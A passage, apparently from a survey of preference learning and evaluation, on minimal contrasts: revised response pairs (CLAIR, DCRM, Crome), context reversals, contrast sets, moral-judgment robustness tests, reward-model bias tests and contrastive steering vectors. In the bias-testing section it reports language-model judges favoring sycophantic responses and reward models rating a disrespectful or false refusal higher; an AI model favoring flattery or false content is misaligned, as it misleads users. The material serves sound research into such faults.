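GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both the top and bottom rows, so comparing the two rows shows the effect of revising an answer instead of writing a new one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the tighter contrast was a major reason for CLAIR's success.

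The evidence is weaker than the third column suggests. Each gain is the best of 18 checkpoints from a training run, which favors erratic runs. On a later version of the test, CLAIR led the second row by a smaller margin, 5.95 to 5.35. With DPO, CLAIR did worse than the second row on both versions. Its revisions were far from minimal, since they shared less than half their words with the original and tried to improve three qualities at once. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much revision is best.

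### When the responses are too similar

CLAIR's poor result with DPO may have to do with the similarity of its paired responses. The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if training makes the preferred response five times less likely and the rejected one twenty times less likely. The fall in the preferred response's probability is called *likelihood displacement*. The probabilities of two responses are especially likely to fall together when the responses share much of their wording.

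*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites evidence for this from earlier researchers, who measured how similarly a model represents the two responses internally. They found that removing the most problematic pairs could reduce displacement more effectively than adding a term to the training objective. CLAIR did best with a method that explicitly raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the other's, which fits this explanation.

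Two other recent papers also warn against close pairs. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that transcribe documents, explains that its training recipe filters out pairs of poor responses that are close in quality because the updates from the two become similar and impair learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that labels for very similar responses may be noisy and expensive. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) classifies pairs with close scores as difficult, but argues that they are useful if developers train on them in the right way.

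"Similar" has two meanings here. Responses can be close in quality, or they can differ in few respects. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, separate these with a score called the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here r is how much higher an existing reward model scores the preferred response, and σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)). The edit distance e is the number of words or parts of words that must change to turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log probabilities under the model before training. A pair scores well if the responses differ a lot in quality but little otherwise. The formula resembles Shubatt and Yang's ratio of the difference in value to the dissimilarity of the options, except that DCRM counts every changed word, even those that don't affect anyone's preference.

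Huang and Goyal trained small language models on different datasets and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the resulting improvement in chat responses. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the difference in quality alone and about −0.5 for each measure of distance.

Huang and Goyal then used the DCRM score to choose pairs from five responses that the same model gave to each prompt. The usual practice is to pair the best response with the worst. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead raised Llama-3.2-1B's win rate against a GPT-4 model from 22.8% to 24.8%. It made almost no difference for Llama-2-7B (22.4% either way). They suspect that this model's responses were already so alike that there was little to gain.

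The most informative result came from removing r from the formula, so that the rule simply picked the most similar responses. The win rate for Llama-2-7B fell to 14.8%, not much better than the 12.6% it had before training. This supports the earlier conclusion that few factors should change, but by a large amount.

Huang and Goyal also give an example of misplaced credit. In one dataset, the response from the stronger of two models always counted as better, as in the bottom row of the CLAIR table. The stronger model used more emojis, and models trained on these pairs picked up its style. Llama-3.2-1B's win rate dropped from 14.2% to 10.3%.

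### Editing one attribute and adding ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) comes closer to true minimal contrasts with a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The version with the better attribute counts as preferred.

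Even a careful edit can change other things. A clearer explanation may also be longer, so length could still take some of the credit for clarity. Crome deals with this by presenting the same two responses again as answers to an unrelated question. Two explanations of photosynthesis, for example, might appear under a question about income tax. Since neither answers the question, the pair counts as a tie. The training penalty for a tie is

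−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure. They then trained reward models on these and the original pairs, and checked how often each model picked the better response in a standard test. For the Bradley-Terry version built on Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 79.1% with ordinary training to 85.5% with Crome. RRM, an earlier method that also adds ties, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%), and Crome did worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

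Every version of Crome that included ties was more robust than a version with only single-attribute edits. We would expect this from the earlier example, in which pairs of equal length did not reduce the weight on length.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that with ideal edits, a reward model's error depends mainly on the number of relevant attributes and only weakly on the number of irrelevant ones. The proof allows attributes to interact in pairs, but it assumes that editing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. That assumption is false, which is part of the reason Crome needs pairs labeled as ties.

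Moya and colleagues study which ties to use. A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally, and its effect grows with the gap between the scores. They therefore suggest choosing the ties with the largest gaps, which requires only running the model on each candidate. In their experiments, a carefully selected set reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random set did. But if an edit meant to change only the style also introduced an error, a good model will score the two versions very differently, and the rule will favor that false tie.

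Correcting a single known bias may not be enough, because training can then exploit the biases that remain, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. Crome's unrelated questions help here because they cover any differences between the responses, without anyone having to list the irrelevant features first.

But the ties come from the designer's decision about what should matter. No one judged the two explanations of photosynthesis to be equally good answers to a question about tax. If people compared responses that differed only in length and split evenly, that would be evidence that they don't care about length on average. A tie that the designer assigns is instead an assumption of the kind Armstrong calls normative, and it treats length as a frame.

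People can reasonably disagree about such assumptions. Srivastava and colleagues list formatting as superficial, while the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines count better formatting as a reason to prefer a response. Like Srivastava and colleagues, *DynaCF* (2026) treats formatting as superficial. It rewrites the formatting, length and tone of a preferred response and takes any change in the reward model's margin as a sign of shortcuts.

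### Keeping the responses and changing the context

All of these methods change a response. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues instead keep both responses the same and change the context until the preference between them reverses. This makes a situation contrast. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other discusses sales. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second is better for a student entering a business competition.

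This design keeps the reward model from learning to favor a response for its length. If the two responses differ in length, the longer one wins in one context and loses in the other. The total penalty for the two labels is −log σ(wd) − log σ(−wd), where w is the weight on length and d is the difference in length. This is at least twice the penalty for a tie, and equals it only when w is zero, so the best weight is zero. The same is true of every other feature that depends only on the response, and nobody has to decide that the feature is irrelevant.

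However, these pairs also push the weights on features that should count in every context toward zero. This happens to accuracy, for example, if one response is more accurate than the other. A reward model therefore needs ordinary pairs as well, and Pitis and colleagues included some when training theirs.

Their dataset contains more than 11,000 such reversals, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. Without the context, the models they tested picked the intended response about half the time, as the design guarantees. The table shows how often they picked it with a context, which was either a short criterion or a longer description of the user's situation:

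| Judge | Short criterion | Longer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model before training on reversals | 87% | 75% |
| Same model after training | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 75% |
| People (100 cases of each kind) | 97% | 95% |

Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the cases easy to avoid ambiguous labels. A criterion such as "considers the economic impact" makes the answer almost obvious. In a harder test, they told models to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. On ordinary chatbot conversations, a model that followed this instruction should have disagreed with almost all of the original preferences. The reward model agreed with 65% of them before training and 52% after, so the context still had too little effect on its ratings.

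*PairPref* (2026) uses pairs of situations to test whether an AI system can tell when a user's known preference applies. Two people checked 200 pairs after the situations in 107 of them were revised. Both confirmed the original label for 180 pairs, but for 16 of the revised pairs both chose the opposite label. Changing a few details of a situation can evidently reverse the right answer even when that isn't the intent.

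### Asking people which features mattered

Another way to find out which features account for a preference is to ask people directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) have people compare two mushrooms and also say which mushroom's color, shape or other features they prefer. The reward model learns from both kinds of answer.

They also ask people to describe which features mattered, and assume that any feature a person leaves out did not affect the choice. This lets them create new pairs without asking more questions. Suppose the first mushroom scores 0 for poison and 1 for size, the second scores 10 and 2, and a forager picks the first because of the poison. Swapping the sizes gives a second pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), from which the forager should still pick the first mushroom. If a person leaves out five features, each can be swapped or left alone, so one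 answer produces 31 new pairs.

Peng and colleagues found that their method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from labels on whole examples did. In a study with people, the extra questions did not significantly increase labeling effort.

The inference from silence can be wrong, however. The forager may slightly prefer large mushrooms but not bother to mention it when one of the two is poisonous. The new label would still be correct, since a difference in size wouldn't persuade anyone to eat a poisonous mushroom. But the reward model would now be trained on pairs in which the forager chooses the safe mushroom whether it is the larger or the smaller one, and would learn a weight of about zero for size.

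The method also depends on people knowing why they chose as they did. The kidney survey and Wu's swapped choices give reason to doubt that they do. Peng and colleagues add that some preferences may not break down into features. Someone can prefer a football to a basketball without a view on size or bounciness.

### Who supplies the label

In CLAIR and Crome, a language model makes an answer "clearer" or "more factual", and the instruction it was given determines the label. No person chooses between the two responses, so the pair is evidence of the language model's concept of clarity and the designer's belief that people want it, rather than a record of human behavior. This is like editing the kidney comparison and then asking a friend of the respondent what the respondent would say. The friend may know the respondent well, but a thousand such answers would still repeat any misconceptions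 the friend has.

How much this matters depends on how often people agree with the machine's labels. The 95% to 97% agreement that Pitis and colleagues report is reassuring, but it comes from cases designed to be easy. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) examines a subtler judgment, which of two corrections of a sentence is better. Three votes by language models decided each label, and four people then judged 100 of the pairs:

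| Language models' votes | Pairs on which people reached a consensus | Language models' label matched it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 31 of 50 | 24 of 31 (77%) |
| 2 to 1 | 19 of 50 | 11 of 19 (58%) |

Keeping only unanimous labels helps, but it usually removes hard cases. Some of the errors were also systematic. When only one of two corrections rewrote the sentence, people preferred the rewrite 83% of the time and the language models only 67%. A reward model trained on the language models' labels would learn this weaker preference for rewrites, and adding more pairs would not correct it.

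It is also hard to check whether a machine's edit is minimal. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models score each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it changes the target feature and preserves the rest. One of the two, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the edits. If a model fails to detect that its change of tone has made an answer less accurate, it may well fail again when scoring the edit.

People may not write better edits than language models do. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), annotators compared machine-written and human-written edits to reading-comprehension questions and often preferred the machine-written ones, which followed the instructions more strictly. The stronger objection to machine-written pairs therefore concerns the labels. If a language model writes the edit but a person chooses between the two versions, the choice is still evidence about people.

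Even then, the choice shows what someone wants from an AI system, which may differ from how they behave. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained language models on answers that people had written and voted on. Giving more weight to popular answers made the models better at predicting votes but worse at predicting what other people would write. Randomly shuffling the weights hurt predictions of what people would write at least as much, so the cause was the uneven weighting and not anything special about popular answers. People who write short, careless replies may still want patient, thorough ones, and a preference label is evidence of what they want.

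## Contrast sets as tests of language models and reward models

Minimal contrasts can also test what a model has learned. In most of these tests, researchers decide in advance how the right answer changes between the two sides of a contrast, then check whether the model's answer changes in the same way.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets as a remedy for shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model that relies on these words will also do well on the test items, because those items come from the same source as the training items.

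A *contrast set* consists of a test item and several slightly edited versions of it. The edits change the right answer but keep most of the accidental clues. One item pairs photographs with a true sentence about two similarly colored chow dogs standing face to face. The sentence becomes false if an editor changes "two" to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats", or "similarly" to "differently".

Gardner and colleagues call a model *consistent* on a group only if it answers every item in the group correctly. A model that ignores number words would get the original sentence and two of the edits right but miss the change to "three". If every group contained one such edit, the model's accuracy would be 75% and its consistency zero, even if it answered every original item correctly.

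The gap between accuracy and consistency depends on how a model's errors are spread. The table gives the consistency for groups of four items:

| Accuracy on single items | Errors fill whole groups | Errors are independent | At most one error per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% |

Someone who guesses on yes-or-no items gets half of them right on average, but gets every item right in only one in 16 groups of four. Larger groups are harder to get entirely right, so consistency scores can be compared only between groups of the same size.

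Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and of sentiment in film reviews. The leading models of 2020 scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Newer models have replaced those, but the method is still used. For many of the datasets, experts wrote 1,000 items in about a week of work. They wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers, so that the sets would not be tailored to a particular model.

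Contrast sets can show that a model has missed something, but a model that passes them may still fail on other edits, because nobody can write every possible edit of an item.

### Training on edited items

Training on edited items might remove any shortcuts they expose. Researchers have tried this with *counterfactually augmented data*, in which crowdworkers edit existing training items so that the right answer changes, and the model trains on both versions.

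The results on SNLI are mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited items helped models on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary items. The edited items could also make models less robust on items designed to be difficult. There is little reason to pay for edits if, as the paper assumes, a crowdworker takes about as long to write an edit as a new item.

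*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) suggests an explanation. Edited SNLI items improved performance on data from another source only when the training set had fewer than 2,000 examples. In larger sets, ordinary items worked better, probably because each new item can bring in features that no editor thought to change. With training set size held constant, models generalized better when there were more types of edits. For example, edits that only change numbers give a model good evidence about numbers but none about colors.

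These findings suggest that a minimal edit is not automatically more useful than an ordinary example. Edits aimed at a known shortcut may still help, and developers use edited pairs in this way when they train reward models.

### Edits that should and should not change the answer

An *invariance test* uses edits that should not change the answer. Researchers need both these edits and label-changing edits, because a very bad model can pass either test alone. A classifier that calls every act moral passes every invariance test. If a classifier labels the original items correctly and reverses its answer after any edit, it gets every label-changing edit right.

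Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, applied both kinds to Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories that crowdworkers wrote around social norms. Its creators had trained a classifier that told moral from immoral actions with 99.8% accuracy. Fitzgerald trained a close replica, based on the early language model RoBERTa, which scored 99.55% on the original test items. Fitzgerald then edited the first 333 stories in several ways:

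| Edit | Should the label change? | Edited items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what happens in the story | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |
| Add wording that suggests a verdict | No | 328 | 71.7% |
| Replace the social norm attached to the story | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Change names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |

In one edit of the first type, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. There are only two labels, and the classifier had almost all the original stories right, so it could get an edited story right only by switching its answer. Its accuracy of 51.6% therefore means that it failed to switch on about half of these edits, not that it was guessing. When the edit changed only an object, as with the cigarettes, accuracy was 26%, so the classifier kept its old answer about three times in four, though that figure comes from just 23 stories.

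The second row contains two different kinds of edit. Some stated a false verdict outright, for example that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space. The classifier still got 77% of these right. Others only hinted at a verdict, and accuracy on them fell to 59%. Fitzgerald illustrates such hints by comparing throwing away children's clothes with throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children.

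Fitzgerald acknowledges that these two phrases may not describe the same act, and that a person might also label some of the reworded stories differently than the originals. If so, some of the classifier's apparent errors were reasonable responses to new information. Fitzgerald did not ask other people to judge the edited stories, so we can't tell how many of the errors were reasonable.

### Adding emotions to contrast sets

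ETHICS, a 2020 benchmark of moral judgments, includes contrast sets. Its justice section has groups of four almost identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the speaker feels justified in expecting a boyfriend to take them to dinner. The expectation is reasonable if it is the couple's anniversary, but not if the speaker has cheated on him.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, published in April, combined these groups with an invariance test. They had GPT-5.1 add the same emotion to all four claims in a group, with phrases such as "feeling joy". Seven language models then rated how acceptable each claim was, from 1 to 7. An emotion might reasonably raise or lower all four ratings, but the reasonable claims should still come out ahead. The next table shows how often the unreasonable claims received the higher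 average rating instead:

| Model | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

Saim and Jiang also report that the difference between reasonable and unreasonable claims shrank in 18% to 58% of groups, depending on the model and the emotion. This is weaker evidence, because random variation in the ratings would shrink the difference in many groups too.

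No people rated the edited ETHICS claims, but four people rated 100 situations, with and without emotions, from another dataset, Social-Chem-101. Their average rating rose by 0.20 points with a positive emotion and by 0.25 with a negative one. In the full set of these situations, Qwen-3-8B's ratings rose by 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones.

Saim and Jiang's conclusion that current models are out of line with people fits the small models but not GPT-5.1, whose ratings moved by only +0.12 and −0.24, no more than people's did. The comparison also favors people, because each person rated all three versions of a situation and could notice that only the emotion had changed and decide to ignore it, while the models rated each version separately.

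Models may be right to consider the narrator's emotion. Several rated an act as more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, and many people would agree that remorse matters. The emotion is merely a frame only if it is irrelevant to judging the act.

### How often verdicts change when the story doesn't

Longer stories leave more room for edits that seem irrelevant. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each one, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. The possible verdicts were the narrator, the other party, everyone, no one, or no verdict. They also changed how they asked for the verdict, using 100 unedited dilemmas for the figures here:

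| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a sentence, or change or add a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Add a remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retell the story from another point of view or in a more neutral style | 24.3% |
| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Move the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Present the story without asking for a verdict | 55.0% |

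The trivial edits probably had a small effect. The researchers consider it no larger than noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of the unedited dilemmas. But that 8.3% is how often there was any disagreement among three runs, while the 7.5% is how often a single verdict on the edited story differed from the majority of those three runs. By a rough calculation, one more run of the unedited story would have differed from the majority only about 3% to 6% of the time. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after an edit, although its three runs disagreed on just 3.9% of dilemmas.

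Retelling the story had a much larger effect than noise could explain. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which the researchers also adapted to each format. Changing the instructions alone altered more than a fifth of the verdicts.

The last row differs from the others because the models were not asked for a verdict. They mostly gave support and practical advice, and another language model sorted their responses into the five verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of such responses, they agreed on 66% of them. Even so, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, a drop that is hard to explain by sorting errors.

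The remarks meant to shift blame may also be relevant. One adds a new fact, that the narrator has reacted this way before. Another replaces the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". In a dilemma about a man who questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, this change led three of the four models to blame him when they had previously blamed no one. They may have treated his confidence as evidence about how he treats her.

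Models changed their verdicts most often on dilemmas where their answers already varied between runs, much as people's answers are least stable near their indifference points. Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied how they asked.

Two people checked 100 of the edited dilemmas. They agreed that every edit preserved the central conflict, and 94% of the edits passed all their checks. But they did not judge who was at fault, so the study does not show how often the edits would change people's verdicts. The research on framing suggests that they sometimes would.

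### Testing reward models for biases

Researchers can test a reward model the same way, by changing one feature of a response and comparing the scores. This is simpler than testing a person, because a reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so scoring each version once is enough to measure the difference.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting ("structure"), jargon, agreement with the user ("sycophancy") and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. Rewriting may also change the style in other ways, so they had the exaggerated version rewritten again without the feature and compared the two rewrites. Any general effect of rewriting should then appear in both.

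The study tested four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Unlike in the studies of moral edits above, people judged exactly the same pairs as the models, with three people per pair. On average, the models' judgments differed from the majority human judgment in 39.4% of cases.

The reward models preferred the response with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer response only 60.1% of the time. People preferred lists about as often as the reward models did, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Without the human judgments, a researcher who assumed that neither lists nor length should matter would conclude that lists were the more serious bias. The language models that acted as judges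 chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A disagreement rate of 39.4% overstates the models' errors somewhat, because a majority of three people is noisy. If each person gives the more popular answer 70% of the time, the majority of three will favor the other answer in 22% of pairs. A reward model that always chose the more popular answer would be counted as wrong in those pairs.

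Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on new pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The new pairs penalized both features, although the original reward models favored lists no more than people did and favored sycophancy less.

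Researchers can also study a reward model's preferences without deciding what they should be. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked. They had GPT-4o make the preferred response worse, or the other one better, on each of 15 attributes such as clarity and harmlessness. They then recorded which edits reversed the ranking.

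Contrast sets can reveal different reasons behind the same preference. Two small reward models, which differed only in their training data, both preferred a response that declined to reveal who owned a phone number. Making the response less appropriate or less assertive reversed one model's ranking. The other model's ranking did not change after either edit, but it reversed when the response was made less sensitive. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy basis for its preference.

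However, as in the trolley cases, a factor with the same weight can reverse a close decision but not a clearer one, so the change in score is a better measure than a reversal of how much an attribute counts. The score changes also exposed clear faults. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, the second model scored a refusal higher after an edit made it disrespectful to the user or added false information. Two larger reward models had similar faults.

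No people compared the edited responses in this study. Almost everyone would agree that a disrespectful refusal is worse than a polite one, but the subtler attributes would need human judgments.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

All of these tests examine preferences that a model already has. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what a model infers from someone's choices. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and these doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that the patient wants clear explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors.

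The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that speaks informally or a fair one that speaks formally. The user would choose the first if they care about avoiding harm and the second if they care about style.

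Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models, all from April 2025 or earlier: five from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, two Gemini 2.0 models and two Llama 3 models. On average, the models' predictions followed the value in 30% of cases and the style in the other 70%. Every model followed the value less than half the time, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the user's choices do not determine the right answer. The value and the style always occur together in the examples, as waiting time and children did for the kidney committees. If v is the weight on the value and s is the weight on the style, the examples reveal only v + s, while the test depends on v − s. It is therefore unsurprising that 40 examples helped no more than five.

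In the logit choice model, a 30% chance of following the value corresponds to v − s = ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. That number describes the models' default when the evidence is ambiguous. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their design as a worst case and acknowledge that predicting the value is not always reasonable. An assistant's defaults still matter, because real choices are often ambiguous in the same way.

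In a follow-up experiment, the figure rose only to 33% even when the researchers explicitly told the models to generalize from the value. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the style. Yet the models did well on a separate task in which the researchers told them which values the options represented, so the main difficulty may be recognizing the value behind a series of choices.

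In three checks of the materials, people could usually tell values from superficial preferences, matched 98% of options to the intended value and style, and predicted the intended choice in 91% of cases when told which value a user preferred. But people never took the test itself. If they had seen only the user's choices, they might also have followed the style, so we can't say whether 30% is worse than human performance.

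### Known answers and unknown values

People who build a contrast set start with the right answers, whereas contrasts in human behavior are supposed to help us discover them. A classifier has made a mistake if it doesn't change its answer when real cigarettes become candy ones. When the kidney respondent gives the same answer even though Patient A has waited four years less, that isn't a mistake, and we learn that those four years did not decide their choice.

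When a model gives an unexpected answer on a contrast set, researchers count it against the model, or drop the item if the label turns out to be wrong. A high score therefore means that the model agrees with whoever wrote the labels, and it is evidence about human values only if the labels themselves are evidence about human values. In a study of human values, an unexpected answer may be the most informative one in the data.

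In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) come closer to testing models and people in the same way. They used dilemmas without an agreed answer, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. One edit stated the benefits of breaking the moral rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family. They tested 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and asked 132 people about the same edits to 20 of the dilemmas.

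Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule after an edit, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. For most models, the shift was largest when the edit stated the benefits. Among people, the shift was 12.2 points when the edit involved family, 10.5 when it described suffering and 8.3 when it stated the benefits.

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not always respond to the edits as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human majority on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on 35%. But when the edits made the victims' suffering vivid, OpenHermes's shifts across the 20 dilemmas correlated more closely with people's shifts (0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o mini).

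These comparisons are very uncertain. Each person judged only one of the four versions of each dilemma, so each version was judged by at most about 33 people on average. The standard error of a human shift on a single dilemma is therefore around 12 points, as large as the average shifts. Averaged over 20 dilemmas, it is about 3 points, so the differences between the three human figures could be due to chance. A correlation based on 20 dilemmas has a margin of error of roughly ±0.4.

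A larger survey would measure more accurately how people respond, but it would not provide labels for a contrast set. People may break a rule more readily for their family because they value loyalty, or because they find it harder to think clearly when their family is in danger. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal AI system might need to respond less to such edits and a personal assistant more. The size of the human shift is not enough to choose between these, so a developer has to decide what the system should do.

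## Contrastive probes of a model's internal activity

The tests in the previous section use only a model's answers. Anyone who can run a model on their own computer can also record the calculations that produce the answers. A *contrastive probe* compares these calculations between the two sides of a pair to find how the model represents the difference.

A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of often several thousand numbers. *Attention heads* change it by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and *neurons* change it through calculations on that token alone. The numbers that all these parts produce while the model processes a text are its *activations*. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the last token's final hidden state.

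A hidden state of 4,000 numbers specifies a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Many concepts, such as truth and sentiment, seem to correspond to a *direction* in this space. Roughly, the further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

### Averaging the differences over many pairs

The most common way to find such a direction is to average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrate the method with honesty. Take the question "Is the sky often blue?" and append the honest answer, "Yes", to one copy and the dishonest answer, "No", to another. Run the model on both copies, record the hidden state at the answer in one chosen layer, and subtract the dishonest state from the honest one. Then repeat this for many questions and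 average the differences:

s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)].

Here x is the question, y⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior, y⁻ is the answer that doesn't, and a is the hidden state. The result is called a *difference-of-means* direction.

Researchers can classify a new text by measuring how far its hidden states lie along s. They can also *steer* the model by adding λs to its hidden states while it runs, where λ sets the strength. The usual version of steering adds the vector at every token the model generates, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

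Subtracting one side of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share, and using many pairs averages out accidental differences. A confound that usually accompanies the intended difference remains after both steps. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for an honest answer and −1 for a dishonest one, and the second is 2 for the word "Yes" and −2 for "No".

| Question | Honest answer | Dishonest answer | Difference |
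|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer is "Yes" | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (2, 4) |
| Honest answer is "No" | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (2, −4) |

If the honest answer is "Yes" for 80% of the questions, the average difference is 0.8 × (2, 4) + 0.2 × (2, −4) = (2, 2.4). This supposed honesty direction points more toward the word "Yes" than toward honesty.

Suppose we steer the model by adding (2, 2.4), and each unit of either number influences the answer equally. When the honest answer is "Yes", the model's leaning toward it rises by 2 + 2.4 = 4.4. When the honest answer is "No", the leaning changes by 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so steering makes the model slightly less honest. A researcher who tested the vector on a similar mix of questions would see an average gain of 3.44 and might not notice the loss on the "No" questions. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average difference would be (2, 0), and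 steering would help equally on both.

### Confounds in real steering vectors

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound to measure how much it damaged steering vectors. They built a vector for each of ten concepts by subtracting the average hidden state across all ten from the average for that concept. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the vector mostly pointed toward that group, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic direction (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2.

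Their remedy keeps only the parts of the vector along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. This reduced the similarity with the topic to 0.07 and brought the score back to 0.543, without requiring topic labels. A confound that appears only in the target concept's examples would presumably remain. In the main experiments, instructing the model in the prompt still worked better than any vector on the same benchmark.

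A vector can also appear to repair a model's reasoning when it only changes which label the model prefers. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whether a second statement follows from the first or contradicts it. The model always answered that it follows, which was right for "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice".

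Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the average difference between the model's successes and its failures. Adding it on contradiction problems raised accuracy from zero to 100%. But adding it on problems the model had already been solving lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model labeled those as contradictions too. All the failures had been on problems with the same correct label, so the vector mainly captured the difference between the labels.

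The effect of steering also varies from one input to the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Braun and colleagues studied 36 sets with one of the same models, Llama-2-7B, and found this reversal in about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

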